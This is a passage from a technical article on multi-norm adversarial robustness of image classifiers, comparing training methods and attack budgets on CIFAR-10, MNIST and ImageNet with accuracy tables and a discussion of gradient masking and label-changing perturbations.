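| L2 1.5 | 0.614 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 | 83.5 | 37.1 |
| L1 6 | 0.434 | 43.1 | 67.9 | 63.9 | 42.8 | 85.5 | 46.0 |
| L1 9 | 0.531 | 41.8 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 41.4 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| L1 15 | 0.686 | 40.2 | 66.9 | 48.7 | 39.2 | 81.9 | 43.3 |
| L1 18 | 0.751 | 39.8 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 38.0 | 81.0 | 41.9 |

No ball contains another in any row except the first.

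The L-infinity budget affects union accuracy most. Tripling it from 4/255 to 12/255 lowers E-AT's union accuracy by 25 points, while tripling the L1 budget from 6 to 18 lowers it by less than five. The larger L1 budget does reduce E-AT's L1 accuracy by almost 20 points, but most of the additional images that the L1 attack defeats had already failed under the L-infinity attack. L1 limits union accuracy at L-infinity budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and L-infinity limits it from 8/255 upward. Linear interpolation between the measured points puts the switch between 5/255 and 6/255 for both methods.

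E-AT never uses the L2 budget in training, so its four L2 rows come from networks trained in the same way and tested at different L2 budgets. Their L-infinity and L1 accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points, which suggests that random variation between training runs has little effect. The union accuracy hardly changes up to an L2 budget of 1.0, twice the standard one, but falls by 15 points at 1.5, so an experimenter could make the same method look far worse by tripling the standard budget.

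In the other rows, the training budget changes with the test budget, so each budget change also produces a different network. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned with E-AT instead of training from scratch, raising the L1 budget from 15 to 18 increased L1 accuracy from 42.8% to 45.0%, even though the test was harder. L-infinity accuracy fell from 43.5% to 38.9%. The balance of robustness between the norms differed in the two networks, and this difference affected L1 accuracy more than the harder test did.

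RAMP has the higher union accuracy in every row, mostly by three to six points. If the score is the average over the three norms, however, the ranking depends on the budgets:

| L-infinity budget (L2 0.5, L1 12) | E-AT average | RAMP average | E-AT union | RAMP union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 55.4 | 59.1 |
| 4/255 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 53.7 | 57.4 |
| 12/255 | 47.6 | 44.2 | 28.7 | 33.3 |
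| 16/255 | 41.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 | 25.0 |

RAMP trains on the more damaging of its two attacks. As the L-infinity budget grows, L-infinity attacks probably make up more of its training, and it trades L1 robustness for L-infinity robustness. At an L-infinity budget of 12/255, its L1 accuracy is 38.9%, compared with 50.1% for E-AT. RAMP makes a similar trade when the L1 budget is small. At an L1 budget of 6, its L1 accuracy is 51.2%, compared with 63.9% for E-AT, but its union score is still higher because L-infinity accuracy limits the union score at that budget.

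### Differences that the budgets do not explain

Results from different papers can differ by several points at the same budgets. Maini et al. and Croce and Hein used the same architecture and almost the same budgets (0.03 instead of 8/255 in L-infinity) but ranked the training methods differently.

| Training | Union, Maini and colleagues | Union, Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| Multi steepest descent | 47.0 | 43.9 |
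| "Avg" | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| "Max" | 34.9 | 44.0 |

"Max" moves from last place to first even though the budgets are nearly the same. The L1 specialist's results differ even more, with robust accuracy in L1 of 7.9% in Maini and colleagues' paper and 59.5% in Croce and Hein's. The earlier network held up reasonably well against the L1 attack used in its training, but attacks that don't use gradients broke it. Both the training and the tests changed between the two papers, so comparing the columns doesn't separate their effects. Only Croce and Hein's retest of the original multi steepest descent network isolates the effect of the attack.

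The ranking of methods can also depend on whose implementation is used. At the standard budgets, Croce and Hein reported a union accuracy of 46.4% for E-AT on a WideResNet-28-10. Jiang and Singh obtained 44.0% with their own implementation of E-AT and 45.8% for RAMP with the same type of loss, so RAMP beats their E-AT but not the original. Their main comparison, on the smaller ResNet-18, takes the other methods' figures from Croce and Hein. Croce and Hein kept the most robust version of each network, while Jiang and Singh used the last one. RAMP's union accuracy there is 44.0% or 44.6%, depending on the weight of its extra loss term, compared with 44.0% for "max".

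Training data and a robust starting point seem to matter more for union accuracy than model size. At the standard budgets, RAMP reaches 44.0% with a ResNet-18 and 44.6% with the wider WideResNet-28-10, both trained from scratch. Jiang and Singh reach 52.7% by fine-tuning a WideResNet-28-10 that was already robust to L-infinity perturbations and had been trained on extra images. This eight-point gain is larger than the effect of tripling the L1 budget.

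Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, also used a WideResNet-28-10. They introduced SAT and extended it with a small network that learns to add helpful noise to the training images and a loss that rewards consistent predictions across perturbations. When Croce and Hein reported better L1 robustness from training on L1 attacks alone, Madaan and colleagues called the comparison unfair because their method defends against several norms, and they attributed its lower L1 accuracy to the tradeoff between norms. They may be right, but a comparison between two different training methods can't establish this. That would require training the same method once on L1 alone and once on all the norms, then comparing the results at the same budgets and under the same attack.

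The single-budget experiments also help explain why Tramèr and Boneh reached a union accuracy of 61.1% with "max" in 2019, 17 points more than Croce and Hein's "max" network at the standard budgets. Halving the L-infinity budget to 4/255, with the other two budgets fixed, raises union accuracy by about 11 points for E-AT and 13 for RAMP. Tramèr and Boneh also used a smaller L1 budget and no L2 attack, which made the test easier. Most of the gap is probably due to the budgets, but the wider network and the older attacks must also have had some effect, and we can't tell how much from these experiments.

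## MNIST, where budgets can be large enough to change the digit

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, as did Maini and colleagues. The L-infinity budget is almost ten times the one for CIFAR-10, and it causes two problems that hardly occur on CIFAR-10. Networks can learn a shortcut that blocks gradient attacks but doesn't make the networks robust in L1 or L2, and some perturbations within the budget turn one digit into another.

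### The three balls around a nearly black-and-white image

Most MNIST pixels are either black (0) or white (1). The L2 budget of 2 lets an attacker switch four pixels between black and white, since √4 = 2, and the L1 budget of 10 allows ten switches. The L-infinity budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by up to 0.3 at once, but not switch any of them fully.

A corner of the L-infinity ball has an L2 norm of √784 × 0.3 = 8.4 and an L1 norm of 235, so it lies far outside both other balls. However, the limits on pixel values rule out most corners. A black pixel can only get lighter and a white one only darker, so for a purely black-and-white digit just one of the 2^784 corners is a valid image, which shows the same digit in light grey on dark grey. An attack that changes half of the pixels by the full 0.3 still has an L2 norm of 5.9.

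By the hull rule, a linear classifier that is robust to L-infinity perturbations of size 0.3 and L1 perturbations of size 10 is also robust to L2 perturbations up to size 1.74. That would cover the L2 budget of 1.5 that Schott and colleagues used, but not the usual budget of 2, which would need an L1 budget of 13.3.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change. Even if all 20 switch completely between black and white, the L2 norm of the change is at most √20 ≈ 4.5, about half that of the corner of the L-infinity ball. The ball does not contain this change, which alters individual pixels too much, but it extends well beyond the L2 distance at which one digit can become another.

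### How threshold filters block gradient attacks

Mądry and colleagues' L-infinity network withstands L-infinity attacks on MNIST, but earlier researchers had found it no more robust than an undefended network in L1 and L2. They had also noticed that gradient attacks in those norms did badly against it. Tramèr and Boneh explain both findings with the network's first layer. Nearly all of its filters have very small weights. Three have a single large weight, which makes each of them a threshold on one pixel:

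output = α × max(0, pixel − 0.3) or output = α × max(0, pixel − 0.7)

where α is a positive constant. Under an L-infinity attack, a black pixel rises to 0.3 at most, so both types of filter stay at zero. A white pixel falls no lower than 0.7, so it can't cross the lower threshold. This gives real robustness to L-infinity attacks.

L1 and L2 attacks can push a pixel past 0.3, but they can't tell from the gradient which pixel to push. Making a black pixel slightly lighter has no effect on the filter's output below the threshold, so the gradient through that filter is zero. The loss stays almost flat until a pixel crosses the threshold, then jumps. Spread evenly across the image, the L2 budget raises each pixel by 0.07 and the L1 budget by 0.013, far too little to reach the threshold. An attacker who knew which pixels to target could raise 44 of them by 0.3 within the L2 budget, or 33 within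 the L1 budget.

This is an example of gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Decision-based attacks avoid the problem by using only the model's predicted labels. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack works similarly but resets individual pixels to their original values.

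Tramèr and Boneh ran both kinds of attack on 1,000 test images. The gradient attack for L1 is SLIDE, which they developed. The "all" columns count an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack they tried in that norm, including some not listed here. All figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Training | L2: gradient (PGD) | L2: Boundary | L2: all | L1: gradient (SLIDE) | L1: Pointwise | L1: all |
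|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 31.0 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 72.1 | 12.4 |
| L-infinity only | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| L2 only | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| L1 only | 53.0 | 69.7 | 50.6 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 78.5 |
| "Avg" | 77.7 | 64.6 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 53.9 |
| "Max" | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 | 72.1 | 69.6 | 62.6 |

The L-infinity network appears more robust in L2 than the network trained for L2 under gradient attacks alone, but it is about as weak as the undefended network against all attacks together. The gradient attack is stronger in the rows without masking, so a decision-based attack that does better is a warning sign of masking.

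The L2-trained network could have reached a lower training loss by learning thresholds too, since training only tests it against a gradient attack. Tramèr and Boneh call it surprising that it didn't, because the solution it found has a higher training loss but is much more robust to other attacks.

Training on L-infinity attacks encourages the jointly trained networks to threshold pixel values, which weakens the L1 and L2 gradient attacks used in the rest of their training. The Boundary Attack lowers their L2 accuracy 13 to 16 points further than PGD does. Part of the apparent conflict between the norms on MNIST therefore arises because the training attacks fail. It also depends on the data, since thresholding works well only if most pixels are near two values that are more than twice the budget apart. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this condition because its pixels take values across the whole range.

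### Multi steepest descent

Tramèr and Boneh measured a union accuracy of 52.4% for "max" and 49.9% for "avg". The best possible union accuracy was 71.8%, the accuracy of their weakest specialist, the L2 network, in its own norm. "Max" fell 19.4 points short of that, a relative gap of 27%, compared with 8% in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

Maini and colleagues suspected that separate attacks were part of the problem, because each one ignores the parts of the union that lie outside its own ball. In multi steepest descent, a single perturbation starts at zero and goes through 100 steps. Each step has three parts:

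1. From the current perturbation, the algorithm computes one move for each norm. The L-infinity move changes every pixel by 0.01, the L2 move has length 0.1, and the L1 move spreads a change of 0.8 over 5 to 20 pixels.
2. It projects each of the three results onto the ball of the corresponding norm.
3. It keeps the result with the highest loss and continues from there.

The final perturbation always lies in at least one of the balls, although the search may have switched between norms on the way. Switching is easy only at the start, because one L-infinity step has an L1 norm of up to 7.84. Two steps can therefore exceed the L1 budget, and eight can exceed the L2 budget as well. Switching to L1 after that would discard most of the perturbation.

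The networks are small, with two convolutional layers, and all of them classify at least 98.3% of clean images correctly. Maini and colleagues used more attacks than Tramèr and Boneh and restarted most of them ten times:

| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| L2 only | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| L1 only | 0.0 | 38.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
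| "Avg" | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| "Max" | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Multi steepest descent | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

The multi steepest descent network comes within 1.3 points of the L2 specialist and 5.0 points of the L1 specialist, but it falls far behind the L-infinity specialist. On CIFAR-10 at the standard budgets, L1 accuracy suffered most under "max", and L-infinity alone nearly determined the union accuracy. On MNIST, the three norms are almost equally hard for the joint network, and its union accuracy is 4.3 points below its lowest single-norm accuracy.

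They also tested the same network with an evaluation close to Tramèr and Boneh's, without restarts, and got a union accuracy of 65.2%. That is 6.6 points below the 71.8% of Tramèr and Boneh's weakest specialist, about a third of the 19.4-point shortfall for "max". Since the budgets were the same and the attacks matched as far as possible, most of the tradeoff that Tramèr and Boneh measured seems to come from the training method. The network's two scores, 65.2% and 58.4%, differ only because of the evaluation.

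The older methods were also hard to tune. "Max" got above 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of the settings Maini and colleagues tried, while multi steepest descent exceeded 50% in about two fifths. Nearly all the networks stayed above 50% against gradient attacks alone, and the Pointwise Attack caused most of the drop in union accuracy. To get their best "max" network, the researchers had to strengthen the L1 attack and stop training after four epochs, before the network became too specialised in L-infinity.

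In multi steepest descent, adjusting the relative step sizes of the three moves can reduce the number of threshold filters, and the networks then withstand decision-based attacks better. Changing the step sizes made almost no difference to the filters under "max" and "avg". Threshold filters don't fully explain the results, however, because Maini and colleagues found no consistent relation between the number of these filters and a network's robustness.

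They also trained a network without the L2 moves, which tests the hull rule when the L2 budget exceeds the hull radius. L2 accuracy dropped by only about two points, but they measured this drop with PGD alone, which can overstate robustness when gradients are masked. Croce and Hein's E-AT, which also leaves out L2, scored nine points below SAT in L2 accuracy when trained from scratch. A network full of thresholds is also highly nonlinear, so there is little reason to expect the rule to hold closely on MNIST.

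Before either paper, Schott and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each digit and classified an image by which model could reproduce it best. Maini and colleagues quote figures of 80% in L2 but 8% in L-infinity for the plain version, and 77% in L-infinity but 39% in L2 for a version that first turns every pixel black or white. Both L2 figures use the easier budget of 1.5. Thresholding helps greatly in L-infinity but seems to hurt in L2 here too, even though it is built into the model rather than learned.

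Later work has not clearly improved on the 58.4%. In 2022, Croce and Hein reported 56.2% for their best E-AT network on MNIST, but they used different attacks, so the figures don't show which network is more robust.

### Perturbations that change the right answer

Every robust accuracy reported so far assumes that the original label stays correct throughout the ball. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a model that still predicts 3 is wrong, but the test counts its prediction as correct. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. In the more usual sensitivity-based kind, the model's prediction changes even though the correct label stays the same. A budget chosen to preserve the image's meaning would stay below the smallest change that alters the correct label.

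To look for these changes, they compared each of 100 random test images with training images of other digits, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size so that the two digits lined up as well as possible. For L-infinity, they then moved every pixel toward the other digit by at most the budget. For L0, which counts changed pixels, they kept only the pixels that differed by more than half the range and tried to find the few groups that mattered. One author also edited 50 test images by hand.

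Forty people labelled the modified digits, mixed with an equal number of unmodified ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original. All forty agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits, so unclear originals don't explain the results.

| Perturbation | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
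| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L0, median of 25 pixels | 55% | – |

At a budget of 0.3, about a fifth to a quarter of the images can be perturbed so that most people see a different digit. A classifier that always agreed with people would fail the standard test on these images, so its L-infinity robust accuracy could be no higher than about 79%. This estimate comes from 100 images, so the true limit could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 86%. The L-infinity specialists above score 90.3% and 91.1%. Some of their robustness must therefore consist of answers that people would call wrong, and losing that part in joint training may matter little.

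The human study supports this. Mądry and colleagues' network agreed with the new human label on 0% of the successful examples at 0.3, while an undefended network agreed on 33%.

At 0.4 the problem is much worse. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defense certified to classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but keeping the same label under every perturbation this large is largely undesirable.

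As explained in the first section, training at 0.4 should be possible because rounding the pixels restores a black-and-white digit, and the certified network is some evidence that it is. But people don't round pixels when they look at the perturbed image. They see a faint shape appear in the background while part of the original stroke fades, and they read whichever digit the grey shapes look like. Whether 0.4 is a reasonable budget depends on whether the task is to recover the original digit or to name the digit that people see.

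A smaller budget may not avoid the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4 and at L1 budgets from 0 to 15. The larger the training budget, the less often a network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. A network trained at 0.3 keeps only 7% robust accuracy when an ordinary attack is allowed 0.4, so it stops resisting meaningless changes soon after the budget, but it stays insensitive to meaningful changes further beyond it. Rotating and shifting the training images helped, but networks trained this way at large budgets still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

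Tramèr and colleagues argue that no norm can avoid this conflict completely. Suppose a change of size 4 turns one digit into another, while a different change of size 6 leaves the original digit clearly readable. With a budget of 3, the model may still fail on the harmless change, but with a budget of 6, it must ignore the meaningful one. To avoid such cases, a distance would have to place each image closer to every image of its own class than to any image outside it. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

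### Distances between classes

An easier way to calibrate budgets is to measure how far apart images of different classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) did this in L-infinity by finding, for each training image, the nearest training image with a different label. If the smallest such distance is 2r, a classifier that assigns each input the label of the nearest training image is perfectly accurate on those images and robust at r. A perturbation of size r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other.

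The table compares half the smallest distance with the usual budget. For MNIST it uses a budget of 0.3, whereas Yang and colleagues used 0.1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class subset of ImageNet, here at 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Half as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
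| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 1.2 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 18 |

By this measure, every budget is small enough, but MNIST's is the closest to being too large. At a budget of 0.4, the L-infinity balls around the two closest training images of different classes would overlap, so no classifier could be robust on both. Such pairs are rare, since the average distance from an image to the nearest one of another class is 0.99.

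Yang and colleagues conclude from these distances that the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in the data. To check that real networks can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, they trained some with access to the test images, reaching 99.98% robust accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 and 99.99% on CIFAR-10 at 0.031. This shows that such networks exist, but it doesn't show that training can find them without the test set.

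Mislabelled images can distort the minimum distance between classes, so Yang and colleagues removed three images from SVHN and a few from Restricted ImageNet. Mislabelling seems to matter little on CIFAR-10, since *OCCAM* (2024) reports no identical images with different labels in that dataset, compared with 8 among 40,000 images from ImageNet.

The L-infinity distance itself is a bigger problem. It depends only on the pixel where two images differ most, so one unusual pixel can put two similar images far apart. Yang and colleagues also repeated the measurement with random labels. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest image with another label was 0.476, almost the same as the 0.479 with the real labels, so L-infinity distance is a very poor guide to the class of a typical image. The smallest distance did fall, from 0.212 with the real labels to 0.125 with random ones, which they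 take as evidence that the real classes are well separated.

Distances between existing images also don't account for images that someone could construct. No two MNIST training images of different classes are closer than 0.737, yet a change of 0.3 was enough to alter the label people gave to a fifth of the digits. The human study is therefore the better guide for setting budgets that preserve a digit's meaning.

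### How close each budget is to the limit

The three MNIST budgets differ in how close they come to allowing a change of label. In L-infinity, a budget of 0.3 is enough to change the label of many images. In L2, both the L-infinity and the L0 label-changing examples that Tramèr and colleagues used lie outside the ball of radius 2. They didn't search for label changes in L1 or L2 directly, but the L0 examples allow a rough estimate. Each changed pixel moves by between half and all of its range, so a typical example with 25 changed pixels has an L2 norm between 2.5 and 5 and an L1 norm between 12.5 and 25. In both norms, that is 1.25 to 2.5 times the budget.

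These are upper estimates of the true limits, because the search minimised the number of pixels rather than the L1 or L2 norm. A search that minimised those norms directly could find smaller changes, perhaps even within the budgets.

L1 looks tighter if a classifier must be robust around both digits. Suppose two images with different labels differ in k pixels, each black in one and white in the other. Their L1 balls meet if k is at most 20, because the halfway image is then within 10 of both. Their L2 balls meet if k is at most 16, since half of √16 is 2. The L1 ball of one meets the L-infinity ball of the other if k is at most 14, because the L-infinity change covers 0.3 of each pixel and leaves 0.7 for the L1 change. The 3 and 5 that differ in 20 pixels would be just at the L1 limit. Combining L1 with L-infinity adds no new conflict in this simple case, so overlap between the balls of different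 digits is probably not what makes joint training hard on MNIST.

On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity budget also seems to be the closest to allowing a change of label, but it leaves far more room. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers, and other work that used 32/255 to blend one class into another. The smaller value is about three times the usual budget of 8/255 and close to the half-distance of 0.106, or 27/255. A change of 25/255 to every colour value would have an L2 norm of 5.4 and an L1 norm of 301, which are 11 and 25 times the usual budgets. More concentrated changes could probably alter the label at smaller L1 and L2 norms, so these multiples overstate the room left.

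Choosing budgets that preserve the digit would therefore mean lowering the L-infinity budget on MNIST first. The human study tested no budget below 0.3, so it doesn't show how much lower the budget should be. At 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, the ratio ε1/ε∞ would rise from 33 to 100 and the L2 radius of the hull would fall from 1.74 to 1. L1 and L-infinity robustness would then guarantee L2 robustness only up to half the usual budget, even for a linear classifier.

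## ImageNet with an L1 budget of 255 or 40

Researchers who test ImageNet models in several norms agree on an L-infinity budget of 4/255, but their L1 budgets differ by a factor of more than six. Croce and Hein used 255 in 2022. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used 75. Scionis and colleagues used 40 in 2026 and raised the L2 budget from 2 to 3.

### Where the hull radius falls

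At 4/255 and 255, the product of the L-infinity and L1 budgets is exactly 4, so their geometric mean is exactly 2. The ratio ε1/ε∞ is 16,256.25, and the full hull formula gives

255/√(16,256 + 0.0625) = 2.00001

By the same rule, the smallest L1 budget that covers an L2 budget of 2 is 2²/(4/255) = 255. This is the L1 budget Croce and Hein use, so it is just large enough to make L2 attacks redundant for a linear classifier. They may have derived 255 this way, or the match may be a coincidence, since 255 is a natural choice for 8-bit images.

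The other two sets of budgets don't have this property. The table also shows how many of the 50,176 pixels each L1 budget can switch from black to white.

| Source | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Pixels switched | L2 radius of the hull | L1 budget needed to cover L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 4/255 | 2 | 255 | 85 | 2.00 | 255 |
| Singh and colleagues | 4/255 | 2 | 75 | 25 | 1.08 | 255 |
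| Scionis and colleagues | 4/255 | 3 | 40 | 13 | 0.79 | 574 |

For a linear classifier that uses k coordinates equally, with an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 255, the L1 attack is strongest when k is at most 16,256, and the L-infinity attack is strongest when k is larger. With an L2 budget of 3 and an L1 budget of 40, the L2 attack is strongest for every k from 178 to 36,576. A network that is robust in L1 and L-infinity at the 2026 budgets could therefore still be weak in L2, even if it behaved like a linear classifier.

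### The same models at different L1 budgets

At an L1 budget of 255, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 0.0% for an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from Engstrom and colleagues. XCiT-S, a small vision transformer that Debenedetti trained against L-infinity perturbations, had a robust accuracy of 2.7%. At a budget of 40, Scionis and colleagues report 6.8% for an Engstrom model and 36.0% for a Debenedetti model. These figures show the effect of the budget only if the models and test images are comparable.

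The Engstrom model is probably the same in both papers, since both take it from the same public code library, although the model list in the 2026 paper gives neither its architecture nor its training budget. Its L-infinity scores can be used as a check because both papers use the same L-infinity budget. The model scores 29.8% in the earlier paper and 32.2% in the later one. The attack doesn't explain the difference, because the later evaluation used the full AutoAttack, which should lower the score if it changes it at all. But the later evaluation used only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap of 2.4 points could easily come from the choice of images.

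The Debenedetti models are harder to match because XCiT comes in several sizes, and Scionis and colleagues don't say which one they tested. The model they tested has an L-infinity accuracy of 46.0%, compared with 41.7% for XCiT-S in the earlier paper. On 5,000 images, Singh and colleagues measured 41.8% for the small version, 45.2% for the medium one and 47.6% for the large one, so the tested model is more likely to be the medium or large version. Size hardly affects L1 accuracy, however. At a budget of 75, the three versions score 22.7%, 22.7% and 23.7%. Size is therefore very unlikely to explain most of the increase from 2.7% to 36.0%.

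L1 budgets of 255 and 75 can be compared more cleanly, because three models appear in both papers with the same L-infinity and L2 budgets. Two of them, a ResNet-50 and the small transformer DeiT-S, come from Bai and colleagues. In the first two columns of results, the figure from Croce and Hein comes first and the one from Singh and colleagues second. All figures are percentages.

| L-infinity-trained model | L-infinity at 4/255 | L2 at 2 | L1 at 255 | L1 at 75 |
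|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Bai) | 36.7 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 18.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| DeiT-S (Bai) | 35.6 / 36.6 | 40.1 / 41.4 | 3.1 | 21.8 |
| XCiT-S (Debenedetti) | 41.7 / 41.8 | 45.3 / 46.2 | 2.7 | 22.7 |

The two papers' results agree within 1.2 points in L-infinity and 2.6 points in L2, so the models are very likely the same. The smaller L1 budget raises the transformers' L1 accuracy by 19 to 20 points. It also separates the models better, since a test can't rank models that nearly all score close to zero. The ResNet-50 and XCiT-S are less than three points apart at a budget of 255 but almost 19 points apart at 75.

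L1 weakness after L-infinity training depends on the network's architecture as well as on the budget. Singh and colleagues replaced the first layer of several networks, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a few small overlapping convolutions. In a ConvNeXt-T trained from scratch, this raised L-infinity accuracy only from 37.1% to 37.6%, but raised L1 accuracy at a budget of 75 from 8.8% to 18.6%. In the variant Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, L-infinity accuracy rose from 31.7% to 33.5% and L1 accuracy from 4.0% to 23.8%. None of these networks was trained on L1 attacks, and Singh and colleagues leave open why the change helps so much in norms that training didn't use.

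### L2 at 2 and at 3

The L2 results show a similar effect, though the same caution about matching applies. The Engstrom ResNet-50 scores 17.7% at an L2 budget of 2, while the Engstrom model in the 2026 evaluation scores 4.3% at 3. For Debenedetti's models, Singh and colleagues measured 46.2%, 48.2% and 49.4% at 2, from the smallest version to the largest. An unnamed version of Debenedetti's model scores 27.5% at 3, which is 19 to 22 points lower.

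The L2 scores at a budget of 3 are also slightly too high. Scionis and colleagues ran their own combination of attacks alongside AutoAttack, and it lowered the Engstrom model's score from 4.3% to 3.4%, the Debenedetti model's from 27.5% to 25.6%, and another ImageNet model's from 20.3% to 15.5%. In L1, their attacks changed the scores of the Engstrom and Debenedetti models by only 0.1 points.

Whether L-infinity training leaves models weaker in L1 or in L2 depends on the budgets. With an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 255, all four L-infinity-trained models that Croce and Hein tested are much weaker in L1 than in L2. With an L2 budget of 3 and an L1 budget of 40, all ten ImageNet models in the 2026 evaluation are weaker in L2 than in L1 under AutoAttack.

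Without training for several norms, XCiT-S can reach a union accuracy of at most 2.7% (its L1 score) at the 2022 budgets, while the other Debenedetti model can reach at most 27.5% (its L2 score) at the 2026 budgets. Readers can learn little about a network's robustness from either figure without knowing the budgets.

### One epoch of E-AT

Croce and Hein fine-tuned five robust ImageNet models for one epoch with E-AT, which trains on L-infinity and L1 attacks but not on L2 attacks. They used five attack steps for L-infinity and 15 for L1, because the L1 search is harder. An epoch of E-AT took 13.5 hours on their hardware, compared with about six for L-infinity training and 20 for L1 training. The table gives percent accuracy before and after fine-tuning, at budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1.

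| Starting network | Clean images | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L-infinity (Engstrom) | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity (Bai) | 68.2 → 60.1 | 36.7 → 29.2 | 15.6 → 42.1 | 0.0 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 22.6 |
| DeiT-S, L-infinity (Bai) | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| XCiT-S, L-infinity (Debenedetti) | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
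| ResNet-50, L2 (Engstrom) | 58.7 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

For the L-infinity-trained Engstrom model, E-AT raises L1 accuracy by 24.0 points and L2 accuracy by 23.4, but lowers L-infinity accuracy by 2.5 points and clean accuracy by 4.9. After fine-tuning, the union accuracy of every model is within 2.3 points of its L1 accuracy, so L1 is the limiting norm here, whereas L-infinity was the limiting norm at the standard CIFAR-10 budgets.

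The L2-trained ResNet-50 becomes more robust in all three norms and ends with the best union accuracy of the three ResNet-50s. It started with an advantage, because its original training used an L2 radius of 3 and it already had some L1 robustness. With three epochs instead of one, it reaches 57.4% accuracy on clean images and 23.7% union accuracy.

SAT, which also trains on L2 attacks, is slightly less robust than E-AT. Starting from the L-infinity-trained Engstrom model, it reaches 59.4% accuracy on clean images, 26.5% in L-infinity, 38.8% in L2 and 21.1% in L1, with a union accuracy of 19.4%. It loses less clean accuracy than E-AT, but E-AT has higher robust accuracy in every norm, including L2, which E-AT does not train on.

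A stricter test of the hull rule is to compare E-AT with fine-tuning on L2 attacks alone. If robustness in L1 and L-infinity is enough for L2 at this budget, the two should come out close in L2. For the Engstrom ResNet-50, the results are:

| One epoch of fine-tuning on | Clean images | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attacks | 62.9 | 25.5 | 41.5 | 8.4 |
| L1 attacks | 57.7 | 18.0 | 37.6 | 27.4 |
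| L1 and L-infinity attacks (E-AT) | 58.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 24.0 |

E-AT comes within 0.4 points of the L2 specialist's L2 robustness. For DeiT-S, both methods reach 46.1%, and for XCiT-S they reach 51.3% and 51.4%. Training on L1 attacks alone gives 37.6%, 42.9% and 47.1% across the three models, so adding L-infinity attacks raises L2 robustness by three to four points. These results, from both convolutional networks and transformers, are good evidence for the rule at these budgets. They don't test it at an L2 budget of 3 and an L1 budget of 40, where the L2 budget is nearly four times the hull radius.

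### How the L1 budget changes the price

E-AT seems to lower clean accuracy mostly because of the L1 attacks. Fine-tuning on L2 attacks alone leaves the clean accuracy of the Engstrom ResNet-50 unchanged, raises that of DeiT-S by 0.1 points and lowers that of XCiT-S by 1.3. Fine-tuning on L1 attacks alone lowers it by 5.2, 5.4 and 7.0 points, respectively, which is similar to or more than the drop under E-AT. The comparison is imperfect because both runs also dropped the L-infinity attacks, and dropping them can itself raise clean accuracy.

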